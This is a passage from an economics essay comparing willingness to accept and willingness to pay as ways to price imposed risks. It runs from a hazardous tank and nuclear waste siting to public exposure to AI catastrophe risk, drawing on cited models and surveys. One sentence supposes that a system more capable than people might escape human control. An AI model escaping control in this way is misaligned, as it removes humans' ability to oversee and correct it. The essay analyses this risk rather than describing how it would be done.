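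Surveys may also exaggerate moral feelings, because people give up no real money by answering on principle. In *Self-image and valuation of moral goods*, Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter (2012) found that people said they would pay significantly more towards a project of the conservation charity WWF than they paid when the money was real. They attribute the difference to the pleasure people take in seeing themselves as good. If refusing money to accept a danger gives the same pleasure, some people who refuse any sum in a survey would accept a real offer.

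### Anger on a dollar scale

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions* that a person who names a sum may be using dollars to show how strongly they feel, much as they might use a scale from 0 to 6. An attitude, in their sense, is a tendency to view something with favour or disfavour, and its core is an emotional reaction that varies in strength. They think this reaction largely determines people's answers to questions that seem quite different.

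Some of their evidence comes from a study of punitive damages, the sums that American juries add to compensation to punish a defendant. The researchers wrote 28 descriptions of cases in which a company's product had injured someone, and showed ten to each of 899 jury-eligible adults. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, another rated how severely it deserved punishment, and a third set the damages in dollars. The three groups ranked the cases in much the same order. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.80 between dollars and outrage and 0.92 between dollars and punishment.

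The three answers diverged in two further experiments. People rated a company's behaviour as equally outrageous whether the harm was severe or mild, but they wanted more punishment and higher damages when it was severe. The company's size had no effect on their ratings of outrage or deserved punishment, but they awarded more against a large company than a small one, perhaps because a sum that would ruin a small company might have little effect on a large one.

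In another study, 1,441 visitors to a science museum in San Francisco considered 37 public problems, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Ranking the problems by what people would pay gave nearly the same order as ranking them by political support for a solution or by the satisfaction people expected from contributing, with a correlation of 0.84 in both cases.

High correlations do not make the sums meaningless, because people with perfectly consistent preferences would also pay more to solve problems they considered important. The argument that the sums are meaningless is stronger when combined with a second finding, that people often pay little attention to the size of a problem when deciding what they would pay to solve it. According to Kahneman and colleagues, this happens because people picture a typical example, such as one endangered bird, and respond to that picture.

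All this evidence concerns either WTP or punishment, so applying it to WTA requires a further assumption. The woman's position is a little like a juror's, because she too is naming a sum that a company should pay for endangering someone. If she answers as jurors do, her price will depend partly on how rich the owner is, and less on the size of the risk than a valuation of safety should. The New Zealand survey is some evidence against the second prediction, since people there would pay more for a larger reduction in risk. But the interviewers asked about only one size of increase, so nobody knows whether the WTA answers would also have varied with the size of the risk.

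### Offering money to host communities

Governments and companies sometimes offer to pay communities that agree to host a hazardous facility. In a Swiss survey by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, support for a nuclear waste site among people who would live near it fell by about half once the interviewers mentioned payment. If a high WTA reflected only how people value the risk, payment would have raised support.

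Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued that payment crowded out a sense of civic duty. Someone might agree to host the site because the waste has to go somewhere, but lose that reason when the request becomes a commercial offer. Others may see the money as a bribe, or as a sign that the site is more dangerous than they had thought. A community that fears the site needs better evidence about safety, while one that feels insulted may need a different kind of offer.

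The form of the offer seems to matter. *Asking Willingness-to-Accept Questions in Stated Preference Surveys* (Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith, 2016) reports that the economist Carol Mansfield and her co-authors found that people preferred public goods to cash as compensation for a nuisance site near their homes. A new clinic or park may feel less like a bribe because nobody pockets it. It could also reduce any feeling of complicity, since each resident is less of a seller.

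Compensation has sometimes won agreement. Howard Kunreuther and Douglas Easterling concluded that it had helped to site landfills in the United States but had done little for nuclear waste repositories. They thought residents first had to accept that a facility was safe enough and legitimately needed. In 2005, however, about 90% of voters in the South Korean city of Gyeongju approved a repository for less radioactive kinds of nuclear waste, after the government had promised 300 billion won to the host community. Several cities were competing for the site, and each held a vote, so residents could refuse the repository and could see the payment as a prize their city had chosen to pursue.

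These cases differ in too many ways to show which feature caused the different results. They do count against a simple version of the outrage hypothesis, that people will never accept money for bearing a danger. The fairly low average ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay that Horowitz and McConnell found for unwelcome facilities also counts against it, although such averages usually leave out people who refuse any payment.

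### When a refusal counts as a protest

When people in a WTA survey refuse to name a price, analysts usually ask why, then classify some refusals as protest responses and exclude them. This choice can determine whether a project goes ahead.

Suppose 100 neighbours answer a survey about the tank. Seventy name sums that average $3,000, twelve ask for $20,000, and eighteen refuse any sum, which is about the same share as in New Zealand.

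| What the analyst does | People counted | Mean WTA |
|---|---|---|
| Counts each refusal as $20,000 | 100 | $8,100 |
| Leaves out the refusals | 82 | about $5,500 |
| Leaves out the refusals and the $20,000 answers | 70 | $3,000 |

The tank is worth $4,000 a year per neighbour to its owner, so an official would approve it only under the last method. An analyst might defend that method by arguing that the twelve high answers are protests too. Guria and colleagues suspect that some people express disapproval by naming a large but finite sum instead of refusing. But nobody can tell how much of a $20,000 answer is disapproval, and an analyst who removes high answers until the average looks reasonable has already assumed what a reasonable average is.

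Excluding protest responses from both WTP and WTA questions also narrows the gap between the two averages. People who protest against a WTP question usually offer nothing, so leaving them out raises the average WTP. Leaving out people who refuse to sell lowers the average WTA. The ratio of WTA to WTP will therefore be smaller in a study that drops both groups than in one that keeps them, even if everyone gave the same answers.

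Whittington and colleagues list several reasons why WTA questions attract more of these responses than WTP questions. People regularly pay taxes and fees, but few have received money for putting up with pollution, so they may not believe the payment would arrive. Some think it unethical to accept money for a worse environment, and some want to punish whoever caused the damage. Others are bargaining, or would need more than the survey offered. In 1993 an expert panel for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration advised researchers to avoid WTA questions because it considered WTP the "conservative choice". Whittington and colleagues find this reasoning odd, because a lower figure is not necessarily more accurate.

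Better surveys can reduce the problem. Whittington and colleagues suggest asking people to vote yes or no on a single sum, and giving them reason to believe that the vote will affect the decision and that the money will be paid. In *What's bad is easy*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) used 22 potentially taboo scenarios to separate choices people find repugnant from those they find merely difficult or confusing. The difference matters because a clearer question can help people who are confused, but not those who already understand the trade and find it repugnant.

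Some methods for avoiding refusals change what people are deciding. Across six studies with 2,152 participants, psychologists found that people strongly prefer to do no harm when they can, but become much more willing to trade harm for benefits when some harm is unavoidable. A survey could exploit this by asking the neighbours to choose between a small tank with a small payment and a large tank with a large one. Most would probably answer, and the analyst could work out how much money made up for the extra danger. But their answers would not show that they would accept either tank, because the survey would have removed the option of having no tank, which many of them wanted.

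Calling a refusal a protest also assumes that the person has a hidden price. If the woman says that the owner has no right to endanger her, the analyst may set her answer aside as a comment on the question. But a homeowner who turns down every offer for a house is not protesting, and if the entitlement is the woman's, refusing every price is likewise a valid answer.

### Paying for the anger

The simplest argument for including outrage is that WTA is supposed to leave people no worse off by their own judgment. If the woman would resent the tank every time she passed it, $3,000 for the risk alone would leave her worse off. Economists do not usually ask whether people's reasons for disliking noise or ugly buildings are good enough, and it is hard to see why they should treat resentment differently. Charging for resentment would also give owners a reason to behave better, since an owner who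 consulted the neighbours and explained why the tank was necessary might owe less than one who built it in secret.

Outrage should not, however, be included in a VSL. Suppose the woman wants $3,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk and another $2,000 because the owner is imposing it on her. The first sum changes in proportion to the risk, but the second stays the same if her outrage depends on the owner's behaviour and not on the amount of harm.

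| Added yearly risk of death | For the risk | For the outrage | Total WTA | VSL calculated from the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $30,000 | $2,000 | $32,000 | $32 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $50 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $30 | $2,000 | $2,030 | $2.03 billion |

An official who applied the middle row's $50 million to other risks would undercharge an owner who imposed a tiny risk and overcharge one who imposed a large risk. Charging $30 million per expected death plus a fixed sum for each person exposed would be more accurate. The figures are invented, but any part of a price that does not vary with the risk will cause the same errors.

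Counting outrage also rewards people unequally. Whittington and colleagues give the example of a government that once promised free piped water. Three-quarters of households have given up waiting and are willing to pay for it. The others still regard it as their right and experience its absence as a loss, so they value it more. Adding the two groups' values would give the minority more influence simply because they see the matter differently, and a government might think that unfair. Outrage raises the same difficulty, because people who have lived with pollution for generations may have stopped expecting anyone to ask their permission. If owners have to pay for anger, the cheapest place for a tank will be a neighbourhood where residents have stopped complaining.

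Some anger has no good basis. Residents may be furious about a hostel for refugees that endangers nobody, and their distress is as real as the woman's, but few people would want the hostel to compensate them. To pay for her outrage but not theirs, an official must decide that hers is justified, which depends on what she is entitled to. Even justified anger can lead people to ask for more than would make up for the harm. If the neighbours wanted twice as much from a large company as from a small one for the same tank, the difference would look like a fine, and there is no obvious reason why they should receive it.

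### Wrongs that payment does not settle

On another view, anyone who puts a price on outrage misunderstands it. When the woman says that the owner has no right to endanger her, she is making a claim whose truth doesn't depend on how strongly she feels, and the right response is to find out whether it is true. If it is, the owner should stop or ask for her consent, as Nozick would insist. If it is false, she may be owed an explanation but not $2,000.

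The Swiss survey partly supports this view. A price is useful to an official only if a higher offer makes a deal more acceptable, and for some respondents the first offer of money made the deal less acceptable. No sum can measure what these people would need, because they objected to the offer itself. But the vote in Gyeongju suggests that people can object to one way of offering money and accept another, so we can't conclude that payment is always an insult.

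Leaving outrage out of the price can let an official approve a risk without anyone addressing the objections to it. Suppose an official dismisses $2,000 of the woman's price as only anger and values her loss at $3,000. The tank is worth $4,000 per neighbour, so the official approves it without the owner having to ask anyone. Suppose instead that the owner consults the neighbours, lets them inspect the site and gives them a vote. Their anger fades, and they agree to the tank for $3,000 each. The figure is $3,000 in both cases, but in the first the neighbours' objection has been left out of the calculation and never answered.

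## What each measure implies for a public exposed to AI risk

Developers of advanced AI may be endangering people without asking them, as the factory's owner did, but the people at risk include nearly everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) mentions two ways a catastrophe could happen. Someone might use AI to invent a virus far deadlier than smallpox, or a system more capable than people might escape human control. Economists have estimated what it would be worth paying to make such a catastrophe less likely, but nobody appears to have measured how much compensation people would accept for being exposed to the risk. Any figure for that has to start from WTP or from surveys about other dangers.

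### What safety is worth

Jones begins with the VSL of about $10 million that American agencies use. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). But the payment would protect all the years people have left. If the danger came within the next two decades, Jones thinks spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

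Money may not buy much safety, so Jones modeled how much to spend when spending only partly works. In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which a catastrophe that kills everyone may happen. In the baseline case, its probability is 1% if nobody spends anything on safety. Half of that risk is impossible to remove, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest.

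The person should spend on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. This happens when

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If a life is worth $10 million, *V* is about 180 at average consumption. If *η* is only 0.01 and *δ* is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.018, and the person should spend about 1.8% of income on safety. The full baseline calculation gives 15.8% a year, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

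Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%, when the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Jones gave no weight to future generations in these runs.

The model measures what people would pay for safety, not what they would accept for exposure. The same person earns the income, faces the danger and pays to reduce it, and the model includes no developer whom people could ask to stop or to pay them. In earlier work, Jones asked how large a risk of extinction people should take in return for faster growth, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. That is closer to a WTA question, since growth and longer lives serve as compensation, but the model still has one person choosing for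 themselves.

Basing the VSL on WTA would raise compensation more than it would raise the model's spending on safety. With a VSL of $50 million instead of $10 million, compensation would rise fivefold, while baseline safety spending would only about double, from 15.8% of GDP to about a third. Spending rises less because each further dollar buys less safety and is harder to give up.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar argument about nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters together. They estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these in the next decade. They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion, up to $10 billion of which might go to AI safety and governance, and expect them to lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

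Shulman and Thornley define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of under 9 billion. Each American's risk of death would therefore fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million. At a VSL of $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume the benefit comes only after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

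The measures would still be worth their cost with a VSL of $4.3 million, so the case for them does not depend on choosing WTA. It depends more on the assumed reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend as plausible but do not derive in detail. If the measures lowered the chance of a catastrophe by less than about 0.06 percentage points, they would no longer be worth their cost.

Shulman and Thornley think voters would accept a policy based largely on what citizens are willing to pay, because it would seldom make them pay much more than is in their own interest. But someone who thinks safety is worth the money may still object that the people creating the danger should pay.

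### The price of a 1% risk

Suppose AI development exposes every American to a single 1% risk of death. The table multiplies Jones's $100,000 by three WTA/WTP ratios. For comparison, US GDP was about $29.3 trillion in 2024, according to the blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP, and the economic value of generative AI* (2025). The last column uses a developer with a market value of $1.75 trillion.

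| Source of the ratio | WTA/WTP ratio | Payment per person | Total for 330 million people | Years of GDP | Multiple of developer's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who changed jobs | 1 | $100,000 | $33 trillion | 1.1 | 19 |
| Model of large risks | 1.1 | $110,000 | $36 trillion | 1.2 | 21 |
| Health and safety surveys | 5 | $500,000 | $165 trillion | 5.6 | 94 |

The gap between $100,000 and $110,000 hardly matters, because estimates of the VSL differ by much more than 10%. The $500,000 figure needs more caution, since it comes from surveys about changes such as one more injury per 10,000 bottles of insecticide, not a 1 in 100 chance of death.

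The ratio for AI might be lower than 5. Viscusi and Huber traced much of the gap for tap water to the low value people put on small savings on their water bills, and few people would give $500,000 so little weight. But the ratio could also be higher, because the averages leave out people who refuse, and in Greensboro almost everyone refused when the proposed increase in risk was five times as large. A ratio of 5 may therefore be too high for people who would name a price for AI risk, but too low for a public that includes many who would not.

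No developer could pay any of these totals. Dividing up a company worth $1.75 trillion would give each American about $5,300. That would compensate for a risk of death of about 0.05% at a VSL of $10 million, or about 0.01% at $50 million. A government could spread the payments over decades, but if it raised the money through general taxation, it would be compensating people with their own money. The only other source large enough is the growth that AI might produce, which nobody can be sure of.

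### What people say they would accept

The closest thing to a WTA survey comes from Australia. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of 933 respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

Fear for their own lives can't easily explain this. If a catastrophe meant certain death, a 1% risk would shorten the life of someone with 40 years left by an average of 0.4 years, while the offer would add 20 years. Some people may have doubted that the benefits would arrive or that the risk would stay at 1%, since only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Others may have cared more about humanity's survival than their own, or thought that nobody had the right to take such a gamble.

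The survey also had a question closer to WTP, in which respondents would give up years of benefits in return for safety. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. The two questions involved different risks and different kinds of payment, so the answers do not give a WTA/WTP ratio.

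American polls have asked which AI policies people support, not how much they would pay to avoid the risk or accept to bear it. The Future of Life Institute reports that 64% of American adults want an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. A June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most supported measures for deploying AI safely rather than an outright ban or no restrictions. The same person could give both answers, depending on how much proof of safety they would want before a pause ended.

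People who express a strong opinion about an issue in a poll may not treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. An official should be similarly cautious about a very high price named in a survey.

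### Who would pay, and who could refuse

If WTP should govern both increases and decreases in risk, nobody has to pay the exposed public anything. An official would price a 1% risk at $100,000 per person, or $33 trillion for all Americans, and allow development if the gains were larger. The official would use the same $100,000 even for a person who would refuse any sum to accept the risk.

Under willingness to pay, money would be spent only to buy safety, and it would normally come from the public. Taken literally, this could mean paying the people who create the danger. Shulman and Thornley mention that governments could slow down dangerous technologies by paying researchers large salaries to do other things, but they give this as an example of a policy too costly for voters to accept. Jones asks whether governments should instead tax GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, and spend the revenue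 on safety research. Developers and their customers would then bear more of the cost, but the people exposed to the risk would still receive no compensation.

If WTA should govern imposed risks, each person should receive their price before the danger begins, perhaps $110,000 or $500,000 for a 1% risk. The gap between WTA and WTP matters even for much smaller risks. A developer that exposed every American to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the same risk as the tank's, would impose a loss of $330 billion as measured by WTP. If WTA is five times WTP, the developer would owe $1.65 trillion, nearly the whole value of the company in the table.

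A property rule would be unworkable because it requires everyone's permission, and half the population might refuse a 1% risk even in return for enormous benefits. Someone who favours WTA for large public risks will probably have to settle for a liability rule, under which people who would refuse any sum receive a set payment and face the danger anyway.

Americans also make up only about 4% of the people at risk. People in poor countries can pay less for safety, so an official who used local WTP would value their exposure at far less than an American's exposure to the same danger. Someone with very little money may also accept a small payment. Using one VSL for everyone would avoid this, but it would raise the cost far beyond the totals in the table.

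People who think neither price can justify imposing a risk would object even if everyone received $500,000. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Those passengers could leave the plane, but people exposed to AI cannot avoid the risk by leaving. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged that AI users and the public were the most vulnerable, and that developers and governments were the most responsible for managing the risks. One expert commented that the people affected lacked the power to reduce the danger.

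Nozick would require each person's consent, which in practice would forbid the project. McCarthy might allow it without consent if the benefits were great enough, since nobody could ask 8 billion people for permission, but the developer would still owe compensation. Hammitt would ask people directly whether the benefits justify the harm, and the Australian question about climate change and longer lives comes close to doing that.

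A legislature or a referendum could put such a question to the public. Refusing every sum would then count as a vote against the project rather than as missing data. A majority vote would be much better evidence of agreement than an official's estimate of WTA, but the minority and people in other countries would still not have consented.

### Disputed probabilities

The politician and economist Andrew Leigh, in remarks published by the Australian Treasury (2026), observes that the standard tools of economics suit small changes and risks that economists can price. They work less well for unlikely events on an enormous scale, especially when the probability is uncertain.

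Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. Noetel cites forecasters who put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%, and AI researchers and company heads whose estimates run from 2% to 25%. Jones cites a survey in which researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in an AI survey because many of the questions seemed to be asked from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic AI risk.

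Researchers' disagreement about the size of the risk affects whether any sum could compensate a person for bearing it. In the model of large risks, if a catastrophe meant certain death, a person would accept a 2% risk for about $227,000 and a 10% risk for $2.5 million, but would not accept a 25% risk for any finite sum. Compensation would therefore seem expensive but possible to someone who trusted the researchers' lowest estimate, and impossible to someone who trusted their highest. Under other assumptions, the person would start refusing all offers at a different level of risk, or would always accept some finite sum.

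Pricing a risk from an estimate also requires knowing which outcome the estimate covers. The experts in MIT's survey gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The survey's definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. A 10% chance of $100 billion in damage is an expected loss of about $30 per American if they share it equally, whereas a 10% chance of death is valued at $1 million per person at the usual VSL.

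Whoever pays has a reason to prefer a low estimate of the danger. Shulman and Thornley point out that even when developers act in good faith, those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy a risky system.

### Paying people who may all die

After extinction there would be no estates, courts or developers, so compensation for that risk has to come beforehand.

People also have one less reason to accept a low payment if the risk is that everyone dies, because their heirs would not survive to use the money. But people paid years before the danger arrived could enjoy the money first. In Jones's model the catastrophe comes after ten years, so someone paid at the start might accept less than someone who faced the same risk tomorrow.

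Paying victims afterwards is more practical for smaller disasters. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, examines how to compensate people harmed by AI systems that operate across borders, drawing on schemes for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents. The principles Tran considers include strict liability, under which a developer pays without proof of fault, and a common fund that spreads the cost. These could help the victims of an accident that most institutions survived.

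A large enough accident could still bankrupt the developer. Governments often back up private insurance for nuclear accidents, but Tran asks what would justify using public money to underwrite private technological risks. If governments did this for AI, the public would be insuring developers against liability for harming the public. There seems to be no detailed proposal to pay the public in advance for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

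### Valuing the benefits

People exposed to AI risk may also benefit from AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the choice to develop superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but whose risk of death grows each month without it. Someone who is already ill and expects AI to find a cure might pay to have it developed, so their WTA for the added risk could be negative. But a patient can agree to surgery, while developing AI puts both sick and healthy people at risk, including those who would rather wait.

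Economists have started to use WTA to value AI's benefits. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed American users of AI chatbots in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The mean WTA was $124.50 and the median about $11. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year. In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* updated the total to $183 billion, because there were more users, although each valued the tools slightly less than in March.

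Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose WTA because users already have the tools and would experience their removal as a loss. That is a good reason, but comparing these benefits with risks valued by WTP would bias the comparison towards AI. Suppose the tools exposed every American to a 1 in 20,000 risk of death each year, which would mean 16,500 expected deaths a year. Those deaths would count as a loss of $165 billion at a VSL of $10 million, or $825 billion at a VSL of $50 million. If the WTA/WTP ratio for chatbots is about 1.5, as Tuncel and Hammitt found for ordinary private goods, users would pay about $122 billion for the tools.

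| Benefits measured by | Risks measured by | Value of the benefits | Value of the risks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTP | WTP | $122 billion | $165 billion | Reject |
| WTA | WTA | $183 billion | $825 billion | Reject |
| WTP | WTA | $122 billion | $825 billion | Reject |
| WTA | WTP | $183 billion | $165 billion | Approve |

The risk is invented, but an official who combined two published estimates, the $183 billion and an official VSL, would mix the measures in the same way. At a risk of 1% over a decade, mixing them would not change the decision about these tools, because even measured by WTP, the loss would be about $3.3 trillion a year, far more than the benefits.

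Refusals could bias the comparison further. Twelve per cent of the chatbot users turned down $500, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cut off their calculation at that amount, noting that the true total may be higher. If an analyst then discarded as protesters the people who would accept no sum for exposure to AI risk, the total would include those most attached to AI and leave out those most opposed to it.

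The survey measures only what today's chatbots are worth to their users. It leaves out companies' profits, any harm or benefit to other people, and what future systems might do for science and medicine. Refusing to build a more dangerous system would not take away the present tools, so the relevant benefit is whatever the new system would add. People do not have that added benefit yet, so the argument for using WTA to value today's chatbots does not apply to it.

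### When exposure becomes normal

New technology can quickly become part of people's reference state. In a small survey in December 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median user would accept $0.52 to give up AI tools for a month. By March 2026 the figure was about $11. Better tools probably explain part of the rise, and people may also have come to depend on them.

People can also get used to the danger, and then both valuations shift in the developer's favour. Before a system's release, its benefits are a gain and its risks a loss, so an official who measures gains and losses from people's reference states will weigh $122 billion of benefits against $825 billion of risks and refuse the release. Some years later, shutting the system down would take away something users rely on and give everyone else safety they have stopped expecting. The official will then weigh a $183 billion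 loss against a $165 billion gain and leave the system running. The factory's owner could gain in the same way by installing the tank in secret, but the neighbours had not come to depend on the tank.

Measuring from legitimate expectations would remove this advantage, as it would for the tank. But it is hard to decide what people could legitimately expect of a technology that hundreds of millions chose to use. Using a chatbot to write letters is not consent to a risk of extinction, and many of the people exposed have never used one.

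Much of the possible danger also comes from systems nobody has built yet. People may have grown used to today's AI without accepting the risks of its successors, so an official can still treat each new risk as a proposed change and ask how much compensation people would accept to bear it. If ten releases each add 0.1 percentage points to the risk, and each becomes normal before anyone prices it, the public will bear the full percentage point without any developer having to offer compensation.
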